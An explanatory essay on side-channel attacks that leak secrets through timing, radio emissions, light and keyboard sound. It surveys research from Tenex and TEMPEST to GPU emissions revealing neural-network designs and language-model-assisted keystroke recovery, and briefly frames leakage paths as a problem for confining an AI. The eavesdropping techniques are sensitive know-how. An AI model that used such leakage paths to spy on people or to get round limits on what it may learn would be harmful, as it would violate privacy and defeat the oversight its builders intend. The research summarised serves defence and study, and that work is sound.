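# Side-channel attacks: how secrets leak through physical effects, and what this implies for limiting what an AI can learn

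## What is a side channel?

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from the physical effects of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws, the radio waves it gives off or the sound it makes. It does not target the cipher's mathematics. Researchers have used such attacks on smart cards, phones and shared cloud servers, many of which ran ciphers with no known mathematical weakness.

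Side channels are a topic in computer security, but they also bear on a proposal in AI safety to build capable AI systems that never learn about human beings. The proposal works only if information about people doesn't reach the system along paths its builders overlooked, and side channels are the best-studied case of such paths.

### Guessing a PIN with a clock

Suppose a door lock checks a visitor's guess against a stored four-digit PIN, one digit at a time, and rejects the guess as soon as a digit differs. The program is correct, in that it accepts only the right PIN. A burglar who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may have to try all 10,000 combinations.

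Suppose the burglar has a precise clock and each comparison takes one microsecond. She types 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on up to 9000. Nine guesses fail after one microsecond, but one, say 7000, takes longer because the lock went on to check the second digit. So the PIN begins with 7, and she next tries 7000, 7100, 7200 and so on. At ten guesses per digit, she needs at most 40, and she could save a few by elimination.

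The attacker needs far fewer guesses because she can test each digit separately. She has at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 options to try, instead of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. This works only if the lock allows dozens of wrong guesses, the PIN stays the same throughout, and a one-microsecond difference can be detected despite other variation in the response time.

The keypad and the accept-or-reject signal are the lock's *intended channel*, the inputs and outputs that its designers specified and analysed. The response time is a *side channel*, a path through which a system reveals information by effects its designers did not intend as output. The *observer* is the person, program or learning system that measures the leakage and draws inferences from it. A *trace* is one recording of a physical quantity over time while the device does one operation. The burglar had only a single number per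 guess, which is not a trace. If she had recorded the lock's power draw from start to finish, she might have seen a small bump for each comparison and counted the bumps.

The burglar also needed to know beforehand that the lock compares from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. Without this model, she could have learned very little from the times. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who first models what effects each possible cause would have, then reasons back from the observed effects to the causes.

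A real system had nearly the same flaw. On Tenex, an early time-sharing operating system, a program could ask for access to another directory by supplying its password, which Tenex compared one character at a time. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes the attack. The attacker places the guess in memory so that its first character is the last one on a page (a fixed-size block of memory) and the following page is unassigned. If the character is wrong, Tenex reports a bad password. If it is right, Tenex tries to read the next character and reports the unassigned page instead. The attacker then shifts the guess so that its second character is the last one on the page, and repeats. This finds a password of *n* characters in 64*n* tries on average, where blind guessing would need 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters that is 512 tries against roughly 36 million billion. Tenex imposed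 a three-second delay after every wrong password to deter guessing, but over 512 tries that adds up to less than half an hour.

The Tenex password leaked through the system's report of a missing page, a deliberate service to programmers, rather than through running time or power use. Spreitzer and colleagues found the same pattern on smartphones, so they separate unintended leaks, such as running time and power use, from information published on purpose. Phones let any app read how much memory another app occupied and how much network traffic it had sent and received. Either figure was enough to infer which websites the user visited. These cases still fit the definition because the designers meant to publish a byte count, not a browsing history.

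### Covert channels, bugs and broken ciphers

The definition excludes some related attacks. Spreitzer and colleagues rule out those that exploit software bugs such as buffer overflows, which let an attacker read the memory directly instead of inferring its contents. They also rule out listening to what a device openly transmits, such as the names of familiar Wi-Fi networks that a phone broadcasts unencrypted.

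A *covert channel* is a path not meant for communication that a sender uses deliberately, whereas a side channel leaks information without anyone intending to send it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a program that leaks its customer's data by varying how heavily it loads the machine, while a second program reads the message from the changes in performance. The same physical path can act as either kind of channel.

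To see how a side-channel attack differs from breaking a cipher, it helps to have a cipher at hand. A cipher turns a message into ciphertext under the control of a *secret key*, a string of bits that only the rightful parties hold. The simplest way to combine the two is *XOR* ("exclusive or"), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree:

```
message     1011
key         0110
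ciphertext  1101
```

Applying XOR with the same key again turns 1101 back into 1011. The one-time tape machines of the mid-twentieth century used a random key that was as long as the message and never reused. With such a key, the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message's contents. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would give 1101 under exactly one of the 16 possible keys, so an eavesdropper has no reason to prefer any of them, however much computing power she has.

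Most ciphers have no such absolute guarantee and rely on a calculation that nobody knows how to do quickly. A side-channel attack can work without finding a fast way to do that calculation, which is what a mathematical break would require. Suppose the machine that performs the XOR draws slightly more current for every 1 in the message, so that measuring the current reveals the number of ones, which cryptographers call the *Hamming weight*. If the message is 1011, the eavesdropper learns that it has three ones. Only four of the 16 candidates do, so the eavesdropper has ruled out three quarters of them, even though the argument about the ciphertext still holds. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) introduced the general notion of side-channel cryptanalysis, which uses data from a cipher's implementation, and demonstrated a Hamming-weight attack on DES, a former US encryption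 standard.

### Counting the leak in bits

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that an observation reveals about a secret. One bit is worth a halving of the possibilities. In symbols, for a secret *S* and an observation *O*,

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O),

where H(S) is the observer's uncertainty before the measurement and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For *N* equally likely values the uncertainty is log₂ *N*. A random four-bit message therefore starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, learning its Hamming weight leaves 1.97 on average, and the mutual information is 4 − 1.97 = 2.03 bits. The average hides some variety: a weight of zero gives the whole message away, while a weight of two leaves six candidates.

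The same calculation applies to the lock. Learning whether the first digit of a guess is right gives about 0.47 bits. Learning only whether the lock accepts or rejects a first guess gives about 0.0015 bits. The intended channel also leaks, because the lock has to open for the right code, but it leaks about 300 times more slowly.

An attacker can recover an entire key from a vulnerable system by timing it on many different inputs, because each timing reveals something slightly different about the key. Kocher showed this in 1996 in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. He notes that intuition might lead one to expect running time to leak no more than the key's Hamming weight. For a 56-bit DES key, he calculated that this weight carries 3.95 bits of information on average, which leaves the attacker about 52 bits to search. Measuring the same weight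 a thousand times would reduce noise but reveal nothing more about the key.

Mutual information measures how much an ideal reasoner could extract, but not how much work the extraction would take.

### Square-and-multiply

The standard example of a computation that leaks comes from RSA, a cipher with a public key and a secret key. To decrypt a number *y*, the owner of the secret key computes *yˣ* mod *n*, which means raising *y* to the secret exponent *x* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. The number *n* is public. As far as anyone knows, recovering *x* mathematically would require splitting *n* into its two prime factors, which is infeasible when *n* is large enough.

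Multiplying *y* by itself *x* times would take far too long. Computers instead work through the exponent's binary digits from the left, in a procedure called *square-and-multiply*. In the simple version that Kocher sets out, the computer multiplies the running result by *y* if the current bit is 1, skips that step if the bit is 0, and squares the result before going on to the next bit. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, it runs as follows, with every value reduced mod *n*:

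| Bit | Multiply by *y*? | Result | After squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | *y* | *y*² |
| 1 | yes | *y*³ | *y*⁶ |
| 0 | no | *y*⁶ | *y*¹² |
| 1 | yes | *y*¹³ | (finished) |

The order of operations is multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply. Anyone who can tell a multiplication from a squaring in a trace can read the exponent from that list without factoring anything. Each multiplication marks a 1, and two squarings in a row mark a 0 between them.

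An observer who can measure only the total running time learns less. The exponent 11, or 1011 in binary, also takes three multiplications and three squarings, in a different order, so its average running time is the same as that of 13. Total time on its own gives only the number of ones. Kocher got around this by using the fact that each multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others.

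### Sorting the attacks

Side-channel attacks can be sorted by what the observer measures. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) lists power consumption, electromagnetic emission, heat, sound and time among the possibilities. Power has been studied the most, accounting for 36.5% of the work published between 2015 and 2020. Spreitzer and colleagues call all of these physical properties and distinguish them from logical ones, such as the memory and traffic figures on phones, which exist only as numbers in software.

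Attacks also differ in how close the observer must be. Spreitzer and colleagues distinguish local attackers, who hold the device or come very near it, from attackers in the vicinity, who might tap its network connection, and from remote attackers, who only need to get some software to run on it, which a web page can be enough to do. Remote attackers can therefore reach millions of devices with a malicious app, rather than the few that a person with a probe can attack.

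How close an observer must come depends on the available instruments as much as on the quantity being measured. *A Survey of Side-Channel Attacks in Context of Cache* (2023) roughly matches each quantity to a distance. It classes power and electromagnetic analysis as local attacks, sound and light as proximity attacks, and network traffic and the timing of the cache (a small, fast memory that holds recently used data) as remote attacks. This works as a first approximation, but Sanjaya and colleagues also describe attacks that read power consumption without a probe, through RAPL, a monitoring interface built into Intel processors. A manufacturer can unintentionally give attackers such an instrument.

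Some attackers only listen, while others also choose the inputs, as the burglar did at the keypad, so they can pick the guesses that reveal the most. Kocher's basic attack can work from messages that an eavesdropper overhears, while his variant against a faster form of RSA has the attacker submit numbers close to one of the secret prime factors. Surveys usually draw a different distinction, between *passive* attackers and *active* ones who interfere with the device, for example by disturbing its operation until it makes a revealing mistake. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), interference can expose states of the system that would otherwise be inaccessible, but it often leaves evidence, whereas passive observation is hard to detect.

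### What a security proof covers

Cryptographers prove that a cipher is secure within a model. The model usually treats the device as a mathematical function that takes a message and a key and returns a ciphertext, and it specifies what an adversary can see. The XOR argument above, for example, assumes an eavesdropper who sees only the ciphertext. Micali and Reyzin (2004) point out in *Physically Observable Cryptography* that a theory that considers only abstract computation cannot protect against leakage from the physical execution of that computation. An attack that measures the device's current doesn't contradict the proof, because the model doesn't include current.

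Micali and Reyzin's remedy is to include the leakage in the model, so that a proof can cover an adversary who observes the device as it works. The proof still depends on someone describing the leakage correctly. Lampson had met the same difficulty with covert channels. He wrote that confining a program requires listing every channel through which data could escape and then blocking each one, and he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. The three-second delay on Tenex was a sensible defence against guessing passwords using the password check's intended answer, but it did not stop an attacker from getting an answer through the memory system.

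A security proof therefore covers only the channels in its model of the device. Further mathematics on the same model can't show whether it leaves a channel out, because that depends on the device itself.

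## How did radio emissions reveal what secure machines were processing?

No amount of computing can break a one-time tape. But a machine still has to combine the message with the tape, and during the Second World War the US Army and Navy used one whose radio pulses let listeners across the street recover most of a message. The story comes from *TEMPEST*, a secret article by the US National Security Agency, which later declassified it in part. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem of equipment that radiates the information it processes.

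### Why circuits radiate

An electric charge that speeds up or slows down sends out an electromagnetic field. A radio station drives a changing current through an antenna, and the resulting field creates a similar current in any wire it meets, such as a receiver's antenna. *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985) points out that any conductor carrying a varying current is therefore a transmitting antenna, even if nobody designed it as one.

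The strength of the radiated field depends on how quickly the current changes, not its size. Digital equipment switches abruptly between two levels and emits a pulse each time. An abrupt switch contains a wide range of frequencies. The higher frequencies carry less power, but the short wires inside a machine radiate them better. Van Eck found that these two effects can roughly cancel out up to several hundred megahertz.

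Nearby wires and pipes can carry the signal farther than air can. The field from a machine sets up weak currents in power cables, telephone lines and even water pipes. These currents follow the conductor, whereas radiation through the air weakens as it spreads in all directions. The NSA puts the range at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along conductors. Van Eck's most striking example of an accidental antenna was a machine's own mains cable.

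### The Bell 131-B2

The wartime machine was the 131-B2, a mixer that Bell Telephone had sold to the military as secure. A teletypewriter represented each character by five on-or-off signals, and the mixer combined these with the key, much as in the XOR example. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher testing one of the mixers happened to notice that each time it stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that draws a voltage over time) in a distant part of the laboratory. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them. He didn't need the key, because the mixer had to handle the plain text to encrypt it.

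Bell reported this to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny pulses in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the centre's plain text.

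The Signal Corps then asked Bell Labs for a remedy, and within about six months it had three:

- *Shielding* encloses the machine in metal, which holds in the radiation.
- *Filtering* keeps the signal from escaping along power and signal lines.
- *Signal masking* hides the revealing signal among many others.

Bell built a modified mixer using the first two methods, but the Signal Corps rejected it. To contain the signals, Bell had sealed almost the whole machine, so it overheated, and operators and repairmen could hardly reach the parts they needed. The Army also couldn't make the change in the field and would have had to send every mixer back.

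Instead the Signal Corps warned commanders and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. The size was strange because the zone extended only about 50 feet from the middle, and Bell's engineers had read the Varick Street traffic from about 80 feet away.

Nothing more happened for about seven years. The war ended, most of the people involved went back to civilian life, the files disappeared, and the government apparently forgot the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it while experimenting with the same mixer, and reported that it had read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Technicians quickly installed filters, which worked fairly well against signals on the wires but did nothing about radiation through the air.

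The Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, issued a rule to its signals intelligence stations. Each had to control a zone of 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters at once to mask the signals, or obtain a waiver. The NSA describes the 200 feet as "quite arbitrary". Officials chose it because it was the largest zone they thought most stations could maintain. They believed that listening from that distance would be very difficult with the instruments of the day, but they had no hard evidence that it was impractical from farther away.

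### Why merging the spikes failed

Engineers then tested every other cipher machine they had, and all of them radiated. Machines that encrypted with turning rotors also leaked information through their power lines, because the voltage fluctuated with the number of rotors in motion.

In the years up to 1955, engineers made a sensible repair that left most of a leak in place. The five signals of a character had produced five small spikes in sequence, which an analyst could read. The engineers modified the teletypewriters so that all the relays (electrically operated switches) worked at the same moment and produced a single spike. This removed the order of the signals, but the size of the spike still changed with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly.

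A rough calculation suggests why. If every relay that switched had added the same amount to the spike, its height would have shown only how many relays had switched, which is the Hamming weight of the character. Five on-or-off signals allow 32 characters but only six heights, so for a random character the height reveals about 2.2 of the 5 bits. That is already a lot for a message in English, because an analyst can fill many gaps from the surrounding letters. Real relays also differ slightly, so different characters with the same number of ones could have produced spikes of different heights.

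A spike that looked the same for every character would have worked. Engineers also tried this, using a "balanced" system of ten wires that presumably paired each signal with its opposite so that the total never changed, but they found the balance impractical to achieve and maintain. Hydraulic machinery, new batteries and motor generators didn't solve the problem either. Meanwhile, the people looking for leaks were making faster progress than the people closing them, and they soon found that the machines' sound leaked information too.

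The NSA article gives suggestive but circumstantial evidence that people outside the United States used these leaks. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a government-controlled hospital about 100 feet from his cipher centre, and the antenna was gone by the next day.

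### Reading a screen with a television

In 1985, Van Eck, an engineer at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed that a television set was often enough to exploit these emissions. People outside military circles who knew of the problem had assumed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could do so.

The screens of the time were cathode-ray tubes, which draw a picture with a single beam of electrons. The beam sweeps from left to right along each line, working from top to bottom, and redraws the whole picture dozens of times a second. The *video signal* switches the beam on for a bright dot and off for a dark one, so it carries the picture as one long sequence of ons and offs. Anyone who receives the sequence and knows where to break it into lines and frames can redraw the picture.

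The radiation was easy to receive. A terminal amplified the video signal to several hundred volts, far above the level of its other circuits, and van Eck found that the resulting radiation resembled a television broadcast closely enough for an ordinary set to tune to it. The picture was distorted in one way. The field follows changes in the signal, so a long unbroken line would appear only as a dot at each end. Text was still readable because terminals built their characters from separate dots, each with its own pulse.

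The timing was missing. A television station sends a pulse at the start of every line and every frame, and without those pulses the picture slides across the screen both sideways and up or down. Van Eck supplied them from two adjustable oscillators, one running at 15,000 to 20,000 cycles a second for the lines and the other at 40 to 80 for the frames. Both needed constant adjustment until he used the relation between them,

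line frequency = *k* × frame frequency,

where *k* is the number of lines on the screen. A screen with 300 lines, redrawn 50 times a second, draws 15,000 lines a second. Once the eavesdropper has worked out *k*, a cheap circuit can divide the line frequency by *k* to get the frame frequency, which leaves only one knob to turn. The whole addition to the television cost about $15.

Van Eck's often-repeated range of a kilometre was an estimate. With a simple antenna, he got a clear picture at about 50 metres from terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres from those in metal. He then allowed for a directional antenna (10 decibels), helpful reflections (3 decibels), and the terminals' stronger emissions at frequencies his television couldn't receive. In open space, the antenna and reflections would extend 50 metres to a little over 220, so the rest of the kilometre depends on those stronger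 emissions.

The practical demonstrations were still hard to dismiss. In February 1985 van Eck and the BBC parked a van with a 10-metre mast in London and picked up the contents of screens inside buildings. They worked in broad daylight with many people watching, and nobody asked what they were doing. The Dutch radio authorities had also received complaints from people whose televisions showed information from a nearby travel agency. None of the terminals van Eck tested exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference, which were meant to protect broadcasts, not secrets.

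Van Eck's results also cast doubt on crowding machines together for protection, the idea behind the rule of ten teletypewriters. Every terminal radiates most strongly at its own resonant frequencies, and these differed even between two units of the same model, so an eavesdropper could tune to one terminal and largely ignore its neighbours. Van Eck thought shielding would work but might double or triple the price of a terminal. He suggested instead drawing the lines of the screen in a secret, changing order, which would cost about $20 per terminal.

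### Flat panels and reflected light

Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, found that flat panels are also vulnerable to eavesdropping, though many people had thought them safe because they have no electron beam and run on low voltages. He moved a small probe around a Toshiba laptop and detected no significant emissions from the panel itself. The emissions came from the cable, about 30 centimetres long, that carried the picture through the hinge.

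The signal was weak, but a computer sends the entire picture to the panel 60 to 85 times a second even when nothing on it changes, so an eavesdropper can record several frames and average them. The text stays the same in every frame, while random noise partly cancels out. Averaging 16 frames cuts the noise to about a quarter.

Combining frames only works if they line up. Kuhn recorded 12 frames in 160 milliseconds from a laptop that sent out 50 million pixels a second, so more than seven million pixels separated the start of the first frame from the start of the last. If he had misjudged the frame rate by one part in a million, the last frame would have been about seven pixels out of place, enough to smear small letters. He therefore compared the first and last frames by computer and adjusted the rate until they matched. This produced easily readable text from a laptop 10 metres away, behind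 two other offices and three plasterboard walls.

More than a hundred other computers were running in the same building, but they did little to mask the target's signal, because averaging at exactly the target's frame rate suppresses signals that repeat at any other rate. But Kuhn needed much better equipment than van Eck, including a wideband receiver designed for TEMPEST testing.

He also tried to hide the text through its colours. On the cable each colour is a pattern of bits, and the radiation depends on how often the bits change, so he chose text and background colours whose patterns changed equally often. The text almost disappeared at 350 megahertz but was readable at 285 megahertz because, as with the merged spikes, he had removed one difference between the signals and left another. Filling the less significant bits of each colour at random worked better. That noise repeats in every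 frame, as the text does, so averaging can't remove it. The computer has to generate new random bits each time it draws a letter, because reusing the same ones for every "e" makes it easier for an eavesdropper to tell the letters apart.

Cathode-ray tubes also leaked information through their light. The beam lights one dot at a time, so the screen's total brightness follows the video signal, blurred by the afterglow of the coating on the glass. Kuhn, in *Optical Time-Domain Eavesdropping Risks of CRT Displays* (2002), measured this light with a fast sensor, removed the blur mathematically and recovered readable text, even when the sensor could see only light reflected from a nearby wall. Background light is the main obstacle, so Kuhn suggested good room lighting as a defence, although a telescope would help the eavesdropper. This attack does not work on liquid-crystal screens because their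 pixels react slowly and a whole row changes at once.

Newer digital cables, such as DVI and HDMI, encode the picture in a way that changes the bit patterns and makes the received image harder to read. *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024) used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to address this. A software radio picks up an HDMI cable's emissions and turns them into a degraded image, and the network infers what was on the screen. The dataset had about 3,500 examples, about 1,300 of them from real recordings. Averaging recovers only what the signal contains, whereas a network that has learned what screens usually look like may also fill in plausible details. This makes a page easier to read, but it can also put a plausible but wrong digit in something like an account number.

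### Inferring the design of a neural network

Eavesdroppers can also target the program a computer is running. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the design of a neural network from the radiation emitted by a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such networks. The design specifies the series of layers that data passes through, including their types and sizes, and companies often keep it secret.

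The attack, called ModelSpy, relies on parts of the GPU that constantly emit radio waves, such as the clock that paces its memory. Each type of neural network layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which makes the waves stronger or weaker, much as a voice varies the strength of an AM radio signal. Xiao and colleagues picked up the waves near 5 gigahertz with equipment that fits in a backpack, and trained a second neural network to identify which layer was running at each moment of the recording. Because labelled radio recordings take a lot of work to collect, they trained this network first on memory activity logged inside their own GPUs, and then on a smaller set of recordings.

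They tested it on 260 designs that it hadn't seen in training. With the antenna a metre away and no wall between, it labelled 97.6% of the time steps correctly on average across five consumer GPUs. For one of these, the RTX 3060 Ti, they varied the conditions:

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% |
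| Wi-Fi access point in use 1 m away | 88.4% |
| Antenna at 5 m | 86.7% |
| Antenna at 7 m | 42.3% |

Walls made little difference, then, while a few more metres made a great deal.

The attack recovers less of the design than the 97.6% suggests, because that figure is the share of moments in time classified correctly, and a long layer fills far more moments than a short one. Xiao and colleagues compared the inferred list of layers with the true one and needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average, and about 20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. Accuracy fell when the attack was trained on a different GPU from the victim's, to between 85% and 92% within the same product generation and 70.5% across generations. The attack doesn't recover the network's weights, the numbers set during training, which a thief would need to make an exact copy.

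An inferred network design can help an attacker even if it contains errors. Xiao and colleagues built stand-in networks from the designs they had inferred, and used them to find small changes that would make the original network misclassify an image. Averaged over five victim networks on a standard set of images, this worked about 54% of the time, compared with 31% when the stand-ins were a mixture of common designs. However, they tested only one GPU at a time. Large language models usually run on many GPUs at once, and an eavesdropper would have to separate their signals, a problem the researchers left to future work.

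### Making a quiet circuit radiate

All of these eavesdroppers depended on signals that change quickly. A headphone cable emits almost no radio waves because its sound signal varies too slowly, at most about 20,000 times a second. At that frequency a radio wave is 15 kilometres long, and a wire radiates well only if its length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength.

Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, got around this by transmitting a radio wave at the device. Many components, amplifiers among them, are slightly *nonlinear*, which means that their output isn't exactly proportional to their input and includes a small part that depends on the input's square. If the secret signal *S* and the injected wave *C* enter such a component together, that part is proportional to

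(*S* + *C*)² = *S*² + *C*² + 2*SC*.

The last term is the injected wave, with its strength varying in step with the secret. It has the high frequency of *C*, so the device's wiring radiates it well and the attacker can tune a receiver to it. One test used a wave at 80 megahertz, with a wavelength of just under four metres. The leak also grows with the strength of the injected wave, so the attacker can increase it by turning up the transmitter, while an ordinary eavesdropper can only move closer or use a better antenna.

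The method recovered intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 metres away. It worked on most of 11 household devices, including smart lamps and fans, from more than two metres away and through walls. The attacker needs a similar device beforehand to find which frequencies enter and leave it best, and has to transmit a signal, which someone could in principle detect. The recovered sound is distorted, so Yan and colleagues used another neural network to clean it up.

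They tested their explanation in two ways. When they replaced the nonlinear components with plain resistors, the leak vanished. When they left the components in place but switched off the injected wave, they found no trace of the secret signals between 0 and 2 gigahertz, so an inspector who only listened for emissions would have judged all of those components safe.

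## What can be recovered from the sound of a keyboard or a computer?

A microphone planted to overhear conversations in a cipher room also picks up the machines, and the NSA found that ordinary microphones recorded these sounds well enough for analysts to exploit them. Such microphones were found in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow, where a search of the US embassy in 1964 uncovered more than 40. Soundproofing the room with ordinary acoustic tiles made the leak worse, because the tiles absorb echoes that would otherwise blur a recording made inside the room.

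The attack was also easy to stop. A sheet of paper between the keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. Directional microphones worked from hundreds of feet away, but only with a clear line to the machine. The NSA concluded that an eavesdropper generally needed a microphone in the same room, although a telephone left off the hook could serve as one. Researchers have since recovered typed text through a wall and over video calls, largely because they have become much better at analysing the sound.

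### Why keys sound different

A keystroke makes several sounds in quick succession as the switch moves, the keycap hits the base, and the key comes back up with a softer noise. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, says these sounds differ from key to key partly because each key sits at a different place on the supporting plate, much as a drum sounds different when hit near the rim, and partly because each key is made slightly differently. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026) explains that neighbouring keys sound alike because their vibrations take similar paths through the case. The space bar is the easiest to recognise because of its size and shape.

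A microphone never records the key alone. Maurya describes the recording as the key's own sound passed through a filter, which stands for the effects of the keyboard, the room and the microphone. At each frequency *f*,

X(f) = H(f) × S(f),

where *S* is the sound of the key, *H* is the filter and *X* is the recording. On a single keyboard in a fixed position, *H* stays nearly the same, so a program can learn to recognise keys through it. On another keyboard *H* is different, and the same key produces a different recording. The formula is a simplification, since a key's place on the plate affects its sound and is also a property of the keyboard.

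### From a recording to text

The attack usually has four steps. The first is *segmentation*, cutting the recording into one piece per keystroke. Software looks for bursts of energy and cuts around each one. Maurya's pieces start 60 milliseconds before the key goes down and end 200 milliseconds after. Segmentation works best when the keystrokes are well separated, as they usually are. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026) recorded people typing for *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, and the average gap between keystrokes was about 368 milliseconds.

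The second step, *feature extraction*, turns each piece into a list of numbers that describe how strong its frequencies are and how they change. Okada and colleagues use 902 numbers per keystroke and then compress them to five. In the third step, *classification*, a program estimates how likely each key is to have made the sound, for example 60% for F, 30% for G and 10% for all other keys combined.

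The last step uses the fact that people mostly type words. Maurya looks for the text *Y* that gives the largest value of

Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ) + λ log P(Y).

The first part measures how well each letter *yₜ* fits the sound *xₜ* at its position. The second measures how likely the whole text is according to a language model, a program that has learned which letters and words tend to follow one another. The number λ sets how much weight the second part gets. Suppose the microphone has picked up "the do" followed by the uncertain keystroke above, where F fits the sound twice as well as G. If the language model gives "the dog" a hundred times the probability of "the dof", then with λ = 1 "the dog" comes out 50 times as likely overall.

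### Learning a keyboard with and without labels

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Asonov and Agrawal trained a neural network to recognise keys on computer keyboards, telephones and cash machines by their sound. They used labelled recordings, in which they knew which key had made each sound. After training on 100 presses of each of 30 keys, the network recognised about 80% of later keystrokes if the same person typed on the same keyboard. Flower, in a critique presented as slides with the same title, points out that they could tell two keys apart from 15 metres away but ran all their other tests from half a metre. Asonov and Agrawal also gave hints for designing a keyboard whose keys all sound the same.

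An eavesdropper rarely has 3,000 labelled keystrokes from a victim. Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar removed the need for labels in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (2005). Their software grouped keystrokes that sounded alike, without knowing which key each group stood for, and then used the statistics of English to infer the keys. The most common group is probably the space bar, and three groups that often appear together between spaces may spell "the".

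Zhuang told Scientific American that the first guess was right for 60% of characters but only 20% of words. The researchers then corrected the spelling and grammar, used the corrected text to label the sounds, trained a recogniser on those labels and repeated the process. The method recovered up to 96% of the characters from ten minutes of typing.

In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (2023), Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad used labelled data to train a model that recognised 95% of keystrokes on a MacBook from a nearby phone and 93% over Zoom. They trained and tested on only 900 keystrokes from one laptop, and pressed each key 25 times in a row, unlike in normal typing.

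### 150 keystrokes without labels

Ten minutes of typing is well over a thousand keystrokes, but Okada and colleagues needed only about 150, roughly two lines of text, and no labels. They also started by grouping similar sounds, but they gave each group a list of probabilities, such as 50% E, 30% R and 20% W, instead of committing early to one letter. They then hid one keystroke at a time, and a small language model they had trained on web text predicted it from the uncertain letters on both sides.

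A commercial large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then corrects the result. Where the two models' outputs for a phrase roughly match, the program treats the phrase as correct and uses it to label the sounds. It spreads these labels to keystrokes that sound similar, updates the probabilities and repeats the process for 50 rounds. A correctly recovered word therefore helps to identify the same keys elsewhere.

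Okada and colleagues tested this on four laptops and three business-like emails of about 430 characters each, with an iPhone beside the laptop. They scored the results from 0 to 1, subtracting the share of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text. A score of 0.94 on 150 characters means about nine corrections. They also gave the same recordings to a decoder of the 2005 kind and let Gemini correct its output:

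| Keystrokes heard | Full method | Without Gemini | 2005-style decoder, with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.941 | 0.599 | 0.397 |
| 200 | 0.977 | 0.713 | 0.470 |
| 400 | about 0.98 | 0.883 | 0.732 |

All three columns use the same sounds and the same 902 numbers per keystroke, so the differences in score come only from the inference. Gemini helps the older decoder less because it receives only the decoder's final guesses and has no access to the sounds. Even the full method scored only 0.442 with 100 keystrokes, presumably because it had too few correct words to work from.

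In a test with one laptop and one text, the method also detected all 24 presses and releases of Shift and all 23 uses of Backspace, with three false alarms. An eavesdropper could therefore learn what a writer deleted as well as the final text.

The attack still needs human help. Okada and colleagues checked the cuts between keystrokes by eye, corrected them where necessary, and picked out one example of the space bar by ear. Their emails were also in ordinary English, which suits the language models. They varied the laptops and the texts, but these results do not show how much a different typist would matter.

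### Unfamiliar keyboards

An attacker can also avoid collecting labels from the victim by collecting them from other people. In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. They trained programs on some of the keyboards and tested them on others.

Standard programs did badly on new keyboards. The best one that worked directly from the audio recognised 95.3% of keystrokes on keyboards it had been trained on, but only 58.1% on new ones. It had learned each key's sound together with the filter *H*, which differs between keyboards.

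Maurya and colleagues' own program, DECKER, is designed to remove the individual keyboard's effect on the sound. A learned filter first reduces the resonances typical of a particular device. During training, random distortions imitate keyboards that are not in the training data, and a second network is trained to identify the keyboard from the program's internal description of each sound. Training adjusts that description to make the keyboard difficult to identify. A further step makes the descriptions of the same key on different keyboards more alike.

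This raised accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards to 81.3%, compared with 98.9% on familiar ones. Without the learned filter, it fell to 63.7%. In Maurya's further tests, DECKER recognised 82.7% of keystrokes from new typists, 78.9% in noisier places and 74.6% through a different recording device. These were separate tests, so they don't show how accurate DECKER would be if the typist, keyboard, room and microphone were all new, as they would be with a stranger in a café.

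Language models improved the results, but the reported results for whole sentences look too good. Maurya and colleagues say that DECKER recovered 42.6% of sentences perfectly before any correction by a language model, and 72.8% with the help of GPT-4. If each keystroke had an independent 81.3% chance of being right, a 40-character sentence would be perfect about once in 4,000 attempts. Errors may cluster in some recordings, but they would have to cluster very heavily to produce 42.6%. The choice of text may also have helped GPT-4. Every participant typed the same passage, which begins with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", a sentence so well known that a language model can complete it with little help from the sound. The accuracy for single keys is better evidence of what the sound reveals.

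### Passwords, typing style and noise

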